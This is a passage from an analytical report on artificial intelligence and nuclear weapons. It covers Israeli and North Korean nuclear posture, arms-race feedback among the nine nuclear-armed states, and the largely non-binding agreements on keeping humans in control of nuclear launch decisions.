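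Israel's secrecy creates a risk that an enemy could attack its nuclear forces without knowing it. Analysts think some Israeli fighter aircraft can carry nuclear bombs, but Israel does not say which aircraft or where the bombs are. When Iran fired missiles at Israeli air bases in October 2024, Iranian commanders could not have known whether they were aiming at part of a nuclear force, whatever targeting software they used.

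Israel's nuclear forces seem to be changing slowly. Kristensen and Korda report that Israel is believed to be modernising its Jericho ballistic missiles, and that construction at a new site near Dimona, the centre of its nuclear programme, intensified in 2025. The new building could house a plutonium reactor to replace the old one there, which dates from the early 1960s, or some other nuclear facility.

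### North Korea

North Korea's government fears an attack on its leader as well as on its weapons. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it openly plans to strike the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack. Its ally, the United States, has far more capable forces. In September 2022 the North's parliament passed a law that lets the state use nuclear weapons if an attack on its leadership or nuclear command seems imminent. The law also requires a nuclear strike to follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system.

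The fear became more concrete in 2026. American forces seized President Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January, and on 28 February Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior officers. About three weeks later, North Korea's parliament amended the constitution. In May, after South Korean officials described the changes, many news reports claimed that the constitution now required an automatic nuclear strike if Kim Jong Un was killed.

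The claim that North Korea's new constitution provides for an automatic nuclear strike seems to combine two documents. Article 89 of the constitution gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate the authority to use them to a national command body, according to *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026). *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* (Bulin) attributes the wording about an automatic strike to the law on nuclear policy instead. *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* (Financial Express) treats that wording as a new revision, although it matches the 2022 law. *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* (IBTimes UK) noted on 11 May that Pyongyang had not confirmed the reports.

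North Korea published the full text of its revised constitution in November, according to Reddy (2026), *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*. Cole (2026), *North Korea drops new constitution*, lists Kim's greater authority over nuclear forces among four main changes but does not mention an automatic strike. Most likely, the promise of automatic retaliation dates from 2022 and the 2026 constitutional change added the explicit power to delegate.

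It is also uncertain how far Khamenei's death caused the change. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told The Telegraph that Iran was "the wake-up call", and South Korea's intelligence agency also thinks the attack alarmed Pyongyang. But Kim had already ordered a rewrite of the constitution in January 2024, mainly to remove the goal of reunification with the South. North Korea might have drafted the nuclear article before the attack on Iran, or added it quickly afterwards.

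Officers could carry out an "automatic" strike without a computer by opening sealed orders when they lose contact with the capital. No public evidence shows that North Korea has built a machine to do this for them. The South Korean scholar Park Won-gon thinks the new article could allow a nuclear response even if Kim were unable to decide, and might also be meant to speed up pre-emptive strikes.

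Delegating launch authority would make North Korean retaliation more likely but could also lead to a mistaken launch, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of killing Kim before he can give an order, and that his officers would do nothing without one. The attacker then has a 40 per cent chance of facing retaliation. If Kim delegates authority and his officers would use it nine times in ten, that chance rises to 94 per cent. But in a conventional war, bombs may cut Kim's telephone lines while he is still alive. If that happens in one war in five, and the officers then wrongly conclude one time in ten that he is dead and launch, each war carries a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken nuclear strike.

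According to Lankov, the North Korean regime fears satellite tracking most. Iranian media reported that Israeli intelligence followed leaders in Tehran through hacked traffic cameras. This would be harder in Pyongyang, which has few cameras and an internal network cut off from the rest of the world. Kim avoids flying and often travels in an armoured train. Image-analysis software could help an attacker find that train among many others, but only if satellites passed over often enough.

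North Korea has also enlarged its force. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) estimates that the country has 60 to 100 weapons and can make enough material for another 7 to 18 each year. If it used all that material, it would have between about 120 and 260 weapons by mid-2035. Its troops regularly simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean ports, airbases and command posts. Han thinks the build-up is meant to coerce South Korea and make the United States hesitate to intervene, while Lankov stresses the regime's fear. The two readings are compatible, because short-range nuclear weapons under delegated command would help North Korea both threaten a neighbour and survive an attack on its capital.

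### Does the hypothesis fit the nine?

The hypothesis is about how confident leaders feel, which nobody can measure directly. The table's second column is a rough judgement based on the evidence above. "None known" means only that no public source describes one.

| State | Apparent confidence in retaliating | Most automated or least controlled step towards nuclear use | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
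| United States | High | Computers carry a launch order after a person starts the process | Yes |
| United Kingdom | High, if its submarine stays hidden | None known | Yes |
| France | High | None known | Yes |
| Israel | Probably high | None known | Probably |
| India | Moderate | None known | Unclear |
| China | Long low, now rising | None known, but it is moving towards launch on warning | Not so far |
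| Pakistan | Fairly low | None known | Not so far |
| North Korea | Low | A law requiring automatic retaliation, with no known machine behind it | Partly |
| Russia | High, judging by its weapons | Perimeter and Poseidon | Not without further assumptions |

The idea that insecure states take more risks with nuclear automation best fits the states that feel safe. They are weaker support for it than they look, because most armed forces dislike giving up control of nuclear weapons and might avoid automation for that reason alone. A harder test is whether insecure states do take more risks. China and Pakistan have not visibly done so, but both governments are much more secretive than the American one, so outsiders might not know if they had.

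Russia is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its arsenal is very large, and many of its missiles are on submarines or mobile launchers. Yet the Soviet Union developed Perimeter late in the Cold War, when it had far more warheads than Russia has now. Perimeter fits the hypothesis if command counts as part of a second-strike capability, since Soviet leaders might well have been confident that their missiles would survive a first strike but not that they would survive it themselves. But a first strike could also kill the American or French president, and as far as anyone knows neither country has built anything similar. Both seem to rely on other people who could take over and give the order.

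Horowitz argues that Russia is interested in uncrewed submarines and bombers because it sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so may depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but it explains Perimeter less well, because in the 1980s the Soviet Union and its allies had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO did. Missile defence is another possible reason for Poseidon, and the one Putin gave. Russian planners may trust their missiles to survive an attack but doubt that they will get through missile defences in 20 years' time.

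Each of these explanations is reasonable, but together they make the hypothesis hard to disprove. If leaders can lack confidence because of their weapons, their command system, their conventional forces or a shield that does not exist yet, almost any state that automates could count as insecure. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to estimate a state's confidence before looking at what it had automated.

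The type of government may explain the pattern as well as confidence does, since Russia and North Korea, the two clearest cases, are both autocracies. But if three of the nine states are autocracies (those two and China), two states picked at random would both be autocracies 1 time in 12, so nine cases are too few to be sure. North Korea also doesn't fit this explanation well. A dictator who feared that his officers might disobey him would be reluctant to let them launch without him, yet the new constitution allows Kim to give them that power through a body whose members he appoints.

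Insecure states have also found other ways to protect their ability to retaliate. China has built silos and warning satellites, and North Korea has passed a law and may give launch authority to a few trusted officers. These steps need little or no AI, but some could cause a nuclear war by mistake. Horowitz himself mentions that larger arsenals might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. If so, China's build-up could make it less tempted to automate, though its move towards launch on warning leaves its leaders less time to check an alarm.

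## How does one state's move affect the other eight?

When a nuclear-armed state strengthens itself against one rival, it often alarms other states too, because its missiles, satellites and software would also work against them. Analysis of only two states at a time leaves out this effect. How far the alarm spreads is uncertain, since governments respond to one another less consistently than simple models of arms races assume.

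### Seven rivalries and many partnerships

Nine states make 36 pairs. On a rough count, only seven of these are rivalries in which at least one side plans its nuclear forces with the other in mind:

- the United States with Russia, China and North Korea
- Russia with Britain and France
- India with China and Pakistan

These rivalries connect eight of the nine states, with only one route between any two. The route from Pakistan to Britain, for example, runs through India, China, the United States and Russia. Israel is outside the network because its regional enemies have no nuclear weapons.

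The other 29 pairs are allies, partners or states with little reason to fight, and their partnerships connect the rivalries more directly. Britain and France are allies of the United States, which also has defence pacts with Japan and South Korea. China has a long military partnership with Pakistan. Russia cooperates with China but is reportedly negotiating to sell long-range early-warning radars to India, China's rival, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025).

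The Diplomat's *Triangles of Instability* (2020) describes part of the network as two overlapping triangles, India–Pakistan–China and China–US–Russia. China is a partner of both Pakistan and Russia, so India and the US each have to consider facing the other two states in their triangle together. Indian officials already plan for a possible two-front war.

### The chain from the United States to Pakistan

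The best-studied part of the network runs from the United States through China and India to Pakistan. *The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017), a Brookings Institution report, drew on three meetings of scholars and former officials from the four countries. It describes Pakistan as responding to India, India to Pakistan and China, and China to India and the United States.

Because their rivalries are linked, it is hard for any two of these states to agree on limits. Suppose India and Pakistan both promised to stop at 200 warheads. Their limits would be equal, but India's would be less than a third of China's present stockpile of 620, and China would have promised nothing in return. Einhorn and Sidhu think India will be very reluctant to accept limits without Chinese restraint. They also think China may resist limits until the United States restricts the weapons that worry Beijing, chiefly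 missile defences and accurate conventional missiles.

Now that the New START limits have expired, the United States can load more warheads onto its missiles to cover China's new silos. If it does, Russia has to plan for those warheads too, since the same missiles can reach either country. A commentary for the Atlantic Council traces part of this problem to counterforce targeting, which means aiming at a rival's weapons. A state that does this needs more warheads whenever its rivals build more, while the number of cities it could threaten stays the same. If Russia then adds warheads of its own, Britain and France have to decide whether their much smaller forces are still enough.

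North Korea affects China indirectly, by giving the United States a reason to build the interceptors that worry Beijing.

### How many warheads are enough?

A simple rule shows why AI used in surveillance could make a state want more warheads:

Warheads needed = required survivors ÷ (share surviving a strike × share passing defences)

"Required survivors" here means the warheads that must reach their targets for the threat to deter. The figures below are invented.

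| Situation | Share surviving a strike | Share passing defences | Warheads needed for 20 to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 100% | 100 |
| Better tracking halves survival | 10% | 100% | 200 |
| Defences also stop half | 10% | 50% | 400 |

How many warheads a state must add after a setback depends heavily on where it starts. In the second row, the state's surviving share fell by ten percentage points, and it needs 100 more warheads. A state whose share fell from 80 to 70 per cent would need only about four more, 29 instead of 25. The same American tracking software could therefore matter little to Russia, with its submarines at sea, and a great deal to North Korea.

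A state could respond by building more warheads, by using decoys, dispersal or launch on warning to raise the share that would survive an attack, or by adding a new kind of launcher. Su and colleagues cite a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which proposed road-mobile intercontinental missiles in case AI and better sensors exposed American submarines. Most specialists think such exposure is unlikely, but Russia and China would both have to plan for the new missiles even if the submarines stayed hidden.

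The number of weapons that must survive an attack is a political choice, and it can change without any new threat. Some Chinese experts told the Brookings project that China used to rely on "uncertain retaliation", which only required that an attacker couldn't be sure of destroying all its weapons, and that it was moving towards a force sure to retaliate. Under the rule, raising the required number from 20 to 40 doubles the arsenal needed, even if tracking and defences stay the same.

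### How a Chinese build-up could reach Pakistan

Suppose China doubles its arsenal in response to American tracking software, India responds with half of China's percentage increase, and Pakistan responds with half of India's. India's arsenal would grow by 50 per cent, from today's 190 warheads to 285, and Pakistan's by 25 per cent, from 170 to about 212, although the software targeted neither country.

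That calculation lets the effect travel only one way. Einhorn and Sidhu's description has India responding to Pakistan as well, and China to India, so the rises feed back:

| Who responds | Total rise in China | Total rise in India | Total rise in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| India to China, Pakistan to India | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| The same, and India also to Pakistan | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| The same, and China also to India | 150% | 100% | 50% |

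In the last row, the one-way calculation has missed half of India's rise and half of Pakistan's.

More states also make it harder for the responses to die out. If two rivals respond only to each other, their build-up eventually stops if each matches less than 100 per cent of the other's rise. If three states form a chain and each adds together its responses to its neighbours, the limit falls to about 71 per cent. For the eight-state network described above, it is about 48 per cent. So if each state matched half of every rival's rise, the build-up would eventually stop between two states but never settle among the eight.

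### Why governments do not match like this

The assumption that states match their rivals is the weakest part of the calculation. The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022), by Matthew Kroenig, finds little evidence that the United States, Russia and China have built nuclear weapons since the Cold War mainly in reaction to one another. The United States was replacing weapons that were wearing out, and it did not try to match Russia's larger stock of shorter-range weapons. China kept a small force for decades while the Americans and Soviets built thousands of warheads. France and North Korea never tried to match their rivals, largely because they could not afford to. During the Cold War, Defense Secretary Harold Brown complained that the Soviets kept building whether the United States built or cut.

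Kroenig argues that the United States should probably expand its arsenal and accept the risk of an arms race, so he is not neutral. His evidence also covers only responses to nuclear weapons, so it does not test the sizing rule, which describes responses to better surveillance and missile defences. China's worry about American defences and conventional missiles suggests that some states do respond to such capabilities.

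India is another poor fit for the model. According to the paper on India that Einhorn and Sidhu summarise, India did not respond to Pakistan's pace of warhead production or its short-range nuclear weapons, because India sees its own nuclear weapons purely as a means of retaliation. India may also affect China less than China affects India. The paper on China says Beijing had traditionally paid little attention to the nuclear competition in South Asia, though India's longer-range missiles might change that. If China ignores India, the feedback in the table's last row disappears.

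Other assumptions could make the calculation too low. Pakistan might react to the type of weapon India builds as well as the number. India needs long-range missiles to reach Chinese cities, but putting several warheads on one missile, or improving its missile defence, would also help it against Pakistan. States also respond at different speeds. Software can change in months, while a submarine takes decades to develop, so a government may be reacting to a threat that its rival has already abandoned.

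### Sensors that watch more than one state

Satellites can affect a state directly, without the weakening at each step that the chain assumes. Many imaging satellites pass over most of the world, so a constellation that the United States launched to track Chinese launchers would also photograph Pakistani ones. Pakistan would worry less about an American strike than about Washington passing the pictures to India. If Pakistan thought this would halve the share of its weapons that would survive a strike, it would double its arsenal under the sizing rule, compared with the 25 per cent rise that reached it through China and India.

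Ground radars raise a similar problem at shorter distances. If the radars India hopes to buy had the 6,000 km range of Russia's Voronezh warning radars, they could cover Pakistan and nearly all of China. India would then have more warning of a Pakistani attack, even if it had bought the radars because of China. Better warning may be stabilising, but a Pakistani planner might see it as support for India's missile defences.

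### Attacks by an unknown third party

The two effects discussed next are reasoning, since there is no public case of either causing a nuclear alert.

With only two states, the victim of a cyberattack knows whom to blame. With more, it may not. If India found hostile code in its warning network during a crisis with Pakistan, and its analysts had previously put the relative odds of Pakistan, China and everyone else planting such code at 3 to 2 to 1, the discovery alone should leave them only 50 per cent sure that Pakistan did it. An Indian leader preoccupied with the crisis might blame Pakistan anyway and go to war. If China had planted the code, it would have helped to start that war.

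AI may increase the number of possible suspects when a state's forces are disrupted or a false report spreads. Su and colleagues point out that it gives states with limited technology, including non-nuclear ones, new ways to disrupt a stronger state's forces. It also makes forgery easy. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), an opinion essay for the US Irregular Warfare Center, reports that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated in the hours after India's strikes of 10 May 2025. The essay does not say who made the audio. It could have been an amateur, the Indian or Pakistani government, or a third state, and an intelligence officer would have had little time to find out.

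Doubt about who is responsible can also help by giving a leader a respectable reason to wait, but only if analysts report that doubt instead of naming a single culprit.

### Software that allies share

States already pass on weapons and nuclear know-how. Indian analysts have long alleged that China helps Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and in April 2013 Shyam Saran, then head of an advisory board to India's government, said publicly that this help was continuing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The common American view was that China's non-civilian nuclear assistance had largely ended years before. Shipments and visits by engineers at least give outsiders some evidence to argue about, but a program that finds missile launchers in satellite images could be sent abroad as a file, leaving much less to detect.

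If the United States gave India such a program to watch Chinese launchers, India could retrain it on pictures of Pakistani ones, and Pakistan could not tell whether India had done so. China might respond by giving Pakistan a similar program to use against India. India and Pakistan could then both have much better tracking within a year or two, without either having developed it.

Shared software also spreads mistakes. If two allies use the same model to read their separate radars, a flaw could produce the same false alarm in both capitals, and each alarm would seem to confirm the other. An ally's mistake could also cause trouble for the nuclear state that protects it. NATO and the union between Russia and Belarus extend a nuclear guarantee to states without nuclear weapons, which SIPRI notes complicates escalation. If a targeting error led a U.S. ally to hit a Russian nuclear unit, Moscow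 might hold Washington responsible, especially if an American company had built the targeting system.

### A crisis in one region as an opening in another

In August 2019 India changed the constitutional status of Kashmir and took direct control of Ladakh. The Toda Peace Institute argues that this decision affected both China's interest in Aksai Chin, which India claims, and Pakistan's hold on its part of Kashmir. Indian and Chinese troops clashed in the Galwan valley in 2020. South Asian Voices reports that during a border standoff between India and China, some commentators warned that Pakistan might exploit the situation, while others expected it to push India towards the United States.

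AI-assisted surveillance could make such an opening easier to see. If India moved aircraft and air-defence units from the Pakistani border to the Chinese one, software comparing daily satellite images might alert Pakistani officers within hours. The same images could reassure India that Pakistan was not preparing to attack. Which effect dominates probably depends on whether Pakistan wants to exploit the opening, which the software cannot determine.

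Nuclear alerts can spread in the same way. Suppose India fits warheads to some launchers to deter China. Pakistan sees launchers leaving their bases and does not know their targets, so it disperses its own. India now faces a second nuclear alert, although neither China nor Pakistan has threatened to use a nuclear weapon.

### What theory says about three or more players

Three states cannot each have as many warheads as the other two combined. If A has at least as many as B and C together, B can match A and C together only if C has none. The Stimson Center says a triangular nuclear competition is harder to stabilise than a two-sided one. Stability does not require equal numbers, but a combined attack also leaves fewer surviving warheads. If one attacker would leave 20 per cent of a force and a second would independently leave 20 per cent of the remainder, only 4 per cent survives. The state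 from the sizing example would then need 500 warheads instead of 100.

Zagare's *Tri-polar Deterrence* considers one state defending the existing order against two challengers, roughly the position of the United States facing Russia and China. He thinks existing two-state theory is enough if the challengers pursue separate disputes or act as one, but not if the second would move only if the first did. In the game he analyzes in *Two Against One* (2024), the first challenger moves, then the defender, then the second challenger.

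An example with invented values shows how this order of moves can change the defender's choice. Resisting the first challenger means a loss of 6 but prevents a loss of 10, so in a two-state analysis the defender resists. But suppose resisting ties up its forces and raises the chance of an attack by the second challenger from 10 to 40 per cent, and that attack would mean a loss of 20. Resisting then adds another 6 to the expected loss, for a total of 12, and the defender does better to give way. A first challenger that expected this would be harder to deter. If giving way encouraged the second challenger instead, the defender would do better to resist.

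Garg (2026), in *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder*, models part of the problem as a game in which two sides take turns climbing towards nuclear use, and the side that crosses the threshold loses. If each side may climb one or two rungs per turn, then with perfect play on both sides, the side that moves first loses when the threshold is ten rungs away and wins when it is eleven away. Garg also finds that the danger of several simultaneous confrontations equals neither the sum of the separate dangers nor the danger of the worst one. But the model requires players to escalate on every turn, and the result for several confrontations assumes that the side making the last escalation wins, whereas governments want to avoid making it. Garg adds that the theory loses its clean structure with three or more players.

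*Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) models many countries and finds that military strength and nuclear weapons alone cannot make any pattern of alliances stable, so trade or some other tie has to hold it together. Air University's *Asymmetric Core* makes the stronger claim that adding regional nuclear states to three major powers makes simultaneous global stability mathematically impossible, but its abstract gives no proof.

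NSI's *SMA 21st Century Strategic Challenges*, a report that US Strategic Command requested, called theory and research on facing two nuclear-armed near-equals "very thin". There is even less research on all nine states. None of these models includes a false alarm, an attack of unknown origin or software shared between allies, and none estimates how strongly India responds to China or Pakistan to India.

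## What have governments agreed about AI and nuclear weapons?

Governments have agreed very little about AI and nuclear weapons, and none of it is legally binding. The United States, Britain, France and China have promised that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and India supports the same principle. No agreement limits AI in surveillance, conventional strike or cyber operations, where most of the dangers described so far arise. Most proposals to fill part of that gap would require some state to give up an advantage, and few would let a rival check that it had done so.

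### Promises about the decision to launch

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons, in a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That October the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise for the United States, saying that a human would stay "in the loop". In December 2024 Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act, that AI should not weaken the rule requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear order. The provision is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

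On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Peru, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement covers less than the similar 2022 wording. Suppose software merges satellite and radar data into one warning, ranks possible responses and shows them to a president, who picks one within five minutes. This would be compatible with the US–China statement because the president made the decision. The 2022 wording would also require people to be involved in "informing" the decision, which arguably includes checking the warning and drawing up the options.

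China's white paper of November 2025 returned to broader wording about human control of military AI, without tying it to the decision to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026) surveyed China, India and the United States and found too little official clarity to tell where they apply "human control", "human judgement" or "meaningful control" in their nuclear systems.

The term "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) has different meanings in China and the United States. Su and colleagues report that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for monitoring, planning and decision-making. American and Chinese officials could therefore both promise human control over NC3 but mean different systems.

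### The UN resolution and the nine votes

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. Mexico and five other states without nuclear weapons sponsored the draft (United Nations, 2025). *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they do this and to share them voluntarily with other governments, "without prejudice to national security".

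Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, has since explained the worry behind it. He warned that fast processing could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis, though he accepted that AI might also identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six nuclear-armed states among the nine opponents. It does not list the states that abstained, but RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained. India and Pakistan must also have abstained if RSIS counts states outside the NPT as nuclear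 weapon states.

| State | Its promise about human control | Vote on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022, with Britain and France; 2024, with China | Against |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | Against |
| France | 2022 | Against |
| China | 2024, with the United States; broader wording since | Abstained |
| India | Statement of principle at the UN, October 2026 | Probably abstained |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a summit text in 2024 | Probably abstained |
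| Russia | No comparable promise | Against |
| Israel | No comparable promise | Against |
| North Korea | No comparable promise; a 2022 law calls for automatic retaliation | Against |

Britain and France voted against a resolution that quotes their promise, probably partly because the resolution is broader. They had promised human control over actions critical to a decision, but the resolution covers entire command systems and calls on governments to publish their methods. They may also have disliked states without nuclear weapons making demands about nuclear forces.

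The American vote is easier to explain, because the United States also opposed a wider resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi cast the other votes against. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but its delegation now said the resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Britain and France did not oppose the wider text, so their objection was to the nuclear one in particular.

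General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states. The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the following year. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes an Indian delegate at that session, Manish Tewari, telling the UN's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". He also said India was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment.

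### Military AI summits and treaty conferences

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost the support of the United States and China. Both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that included the 2022 wording on nuclear decisions. About 60 governments endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, but China and India did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments taking part signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

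The 2026 NPT review conference might have given human control a more formal basis, but it ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). It was the third review conference in a row to fail. These conferences adopt a final document only if no party objects, so one government can block the whole text over an unrelated dispute. Even an agreed document would not have committed four of the nine nuclear-armed states, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

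On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further than the General Assembly. They called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, explicitly including control of early-warning systems, which the General Assembly's demand had left out. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the parties' meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

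Talks on autonomous weapons are also going slowly, though they could cover the drones that threaten nuclear bases. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened the result of a meeting in November 2026. The agreed text leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding.

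### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence". Neither description mentions nuclear weapons.

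The dialogue was due to continue when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. A few days earlier, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the day after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

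Bessent's version goes further than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers all major operations, which would plainly include a nuclear strike, although he did not say so. It is also weaker, because one officer approving a plan drawn up by software would count as "involved". The two governments have not published a shared text. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI at the summit.

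The US-China AI incident channel is still mostly a plan. The investor Stephen Wu says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that its value depends on whether the text defines an "incident" and on who staffs each end. Public accounts of the Shenzhen summit specify neither. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

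Trump and Xi are next due to meet in Miami in mid-December. They could also raise AI and nuclear weapons through the three-way declaration on nuclear risks that Putin joined in Shenzhen, but the declaration has no timetable.

### What a promise about launch leaves out

Nuclear-armed states mostly want to keep control of their weapons anyway, so they give up little by promising human control over a launch. The promise does not restrict their conventional forces. Using AI for the tasks in the last three rows of this table would not break any existing commitment. The table follows the literal wording of each text, which governments might interpret differently.

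| Use of AI | US–China statement, 2024 | US, British and French promise, 2022 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that launches nuclear weapons by itself | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Software that ranks a president's nuclear options | Not covered | People must be involved | People must keep control and oversight |
| Software that merges satellite and radar warnings | Not covered | People must be involved | Unclear, since the demand does not name early warning |
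| Software that guides conventional missiles to a rival's mobile launchers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Drones that attack a rival's nuclear-capable bombers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An AI agent that breaks into a rival's command network | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Uses of AI that the promises don't cover can still affect a launch decision. Suppose India's software found most of Pakistan's launchers during a war, and India destroyed them with conventional missiles. A Pakistani leader would have to decide whether to use the remaining nuclear weapons before India found those too. Humans alone would make that decision, as the promises require, but they would make it under pressure that India's software had created.

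Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient because it has no agreed definitions, rules or means of accountability. He also warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear sites and provoke nuclear retaliation, and says India launched such an attack on Pakistan in 2025. India did strike bases with nuclear links, but public evidence does not show that autonomous weapons or AI selected them.

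### The Rome appeal, reporting and audits

In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. They addressed it to governments but also asked AI developers to help, and an OpenAI employee, Jason Pruet, took part in a panel there on AI in nuclear weapons systems. Developers' help could be valuable because they often understand a model's failures better than the officers who buy it. But the appeal does not bind companies or governments, and developers can't enforce an agreement. If an American company refused to supply a nuclear command, the armed forces could turn to a competitor or adapt a freely available model.

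Kimball wants the nuclear-armed states to do more than formally commit to human control. Their officers would report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check that they follow good practice. The United States would find reporting easiest, as it already publishes the most. Israel could hardly report on the software of an arsenal it does not acknowledge. Auditors would need to see how a command system works, which an attacker would also want to know, so Russia and China would probably refuse outside auditors, and the Pentagon might too. Reports without audits would still be a useful basis for questions, but a state could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

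Su and colleagues suggest a smaller first step, in which nuclear-armed states tell one another which features of AI systems they find destabilising. They could do this without verification in existing forums, such as REAIM or the working groups of the Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament initiative. States would have to be careful about what they said, though, because a state that named the surveillance system it feared most would reveal to a rival which one worked.

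### Firebreaks

Kimball also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. One firebreak could block any link between AI software and the network that carries launch orders. Another could stop a targeting program from recommending a strike on a known nuclear site unless a senior commander approved it.

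In the earlier example, AI-assisted staff approved 500 targets a day, five of which also belonged to the enemy's nuclear forces. If the program's list included four of those five sites, the firebreak would cut accidental strikes on nuclear forces to one a day. But a state could complete the list only if its enemy revealed the sites it was hiding.

Rivals could not easily verify a firebreak, because its owner could remove it soon after an inspector examined the code. However, a state that wants to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake gains from its own firebreak even if its rival has none, so much of the benefit does not depend on verification. Few governments would refuse to build one, but more would be likely to refuse a treaty that let others inspect it.

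### Keeping nuclear sites off the target list

India and Pakistan have had a limited ban of this kind since 1991, when their agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations took effect. They exchange lists of these installations every January. The agreement names reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, but not missile bases or command posts. It therefore did not clearly protect the headquarters near the Nur Khan air base that Indian missiles came close to in May 2025.

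Extending such a ban to nuclear forces would help weaker states most, and stronger ones would refuse mainly because of the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces. If the ban covered all of China's DF-26 launchers, for example, it would also protect about 200 conventional ones that threaten American ships. If it covered only the nuclear ones, American commanders would have to tell the two apart, which China has an interest in making difficult.

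A ban on attacking early-warning satellites might be more realistic, since there are few of them and the loss of one would be obvious. The United States would gain the most, because it relies on its satellites to detect missiles worldwide. But the same satellites help it shoot down conventional missiles, so China would be agreeing to protect part of US conventional defences. Russia and China might accept if their own new satellites received equal protection. A ban on hacking command networks would be harder to police, because code planted for spying looks much like code planted for sabotage.

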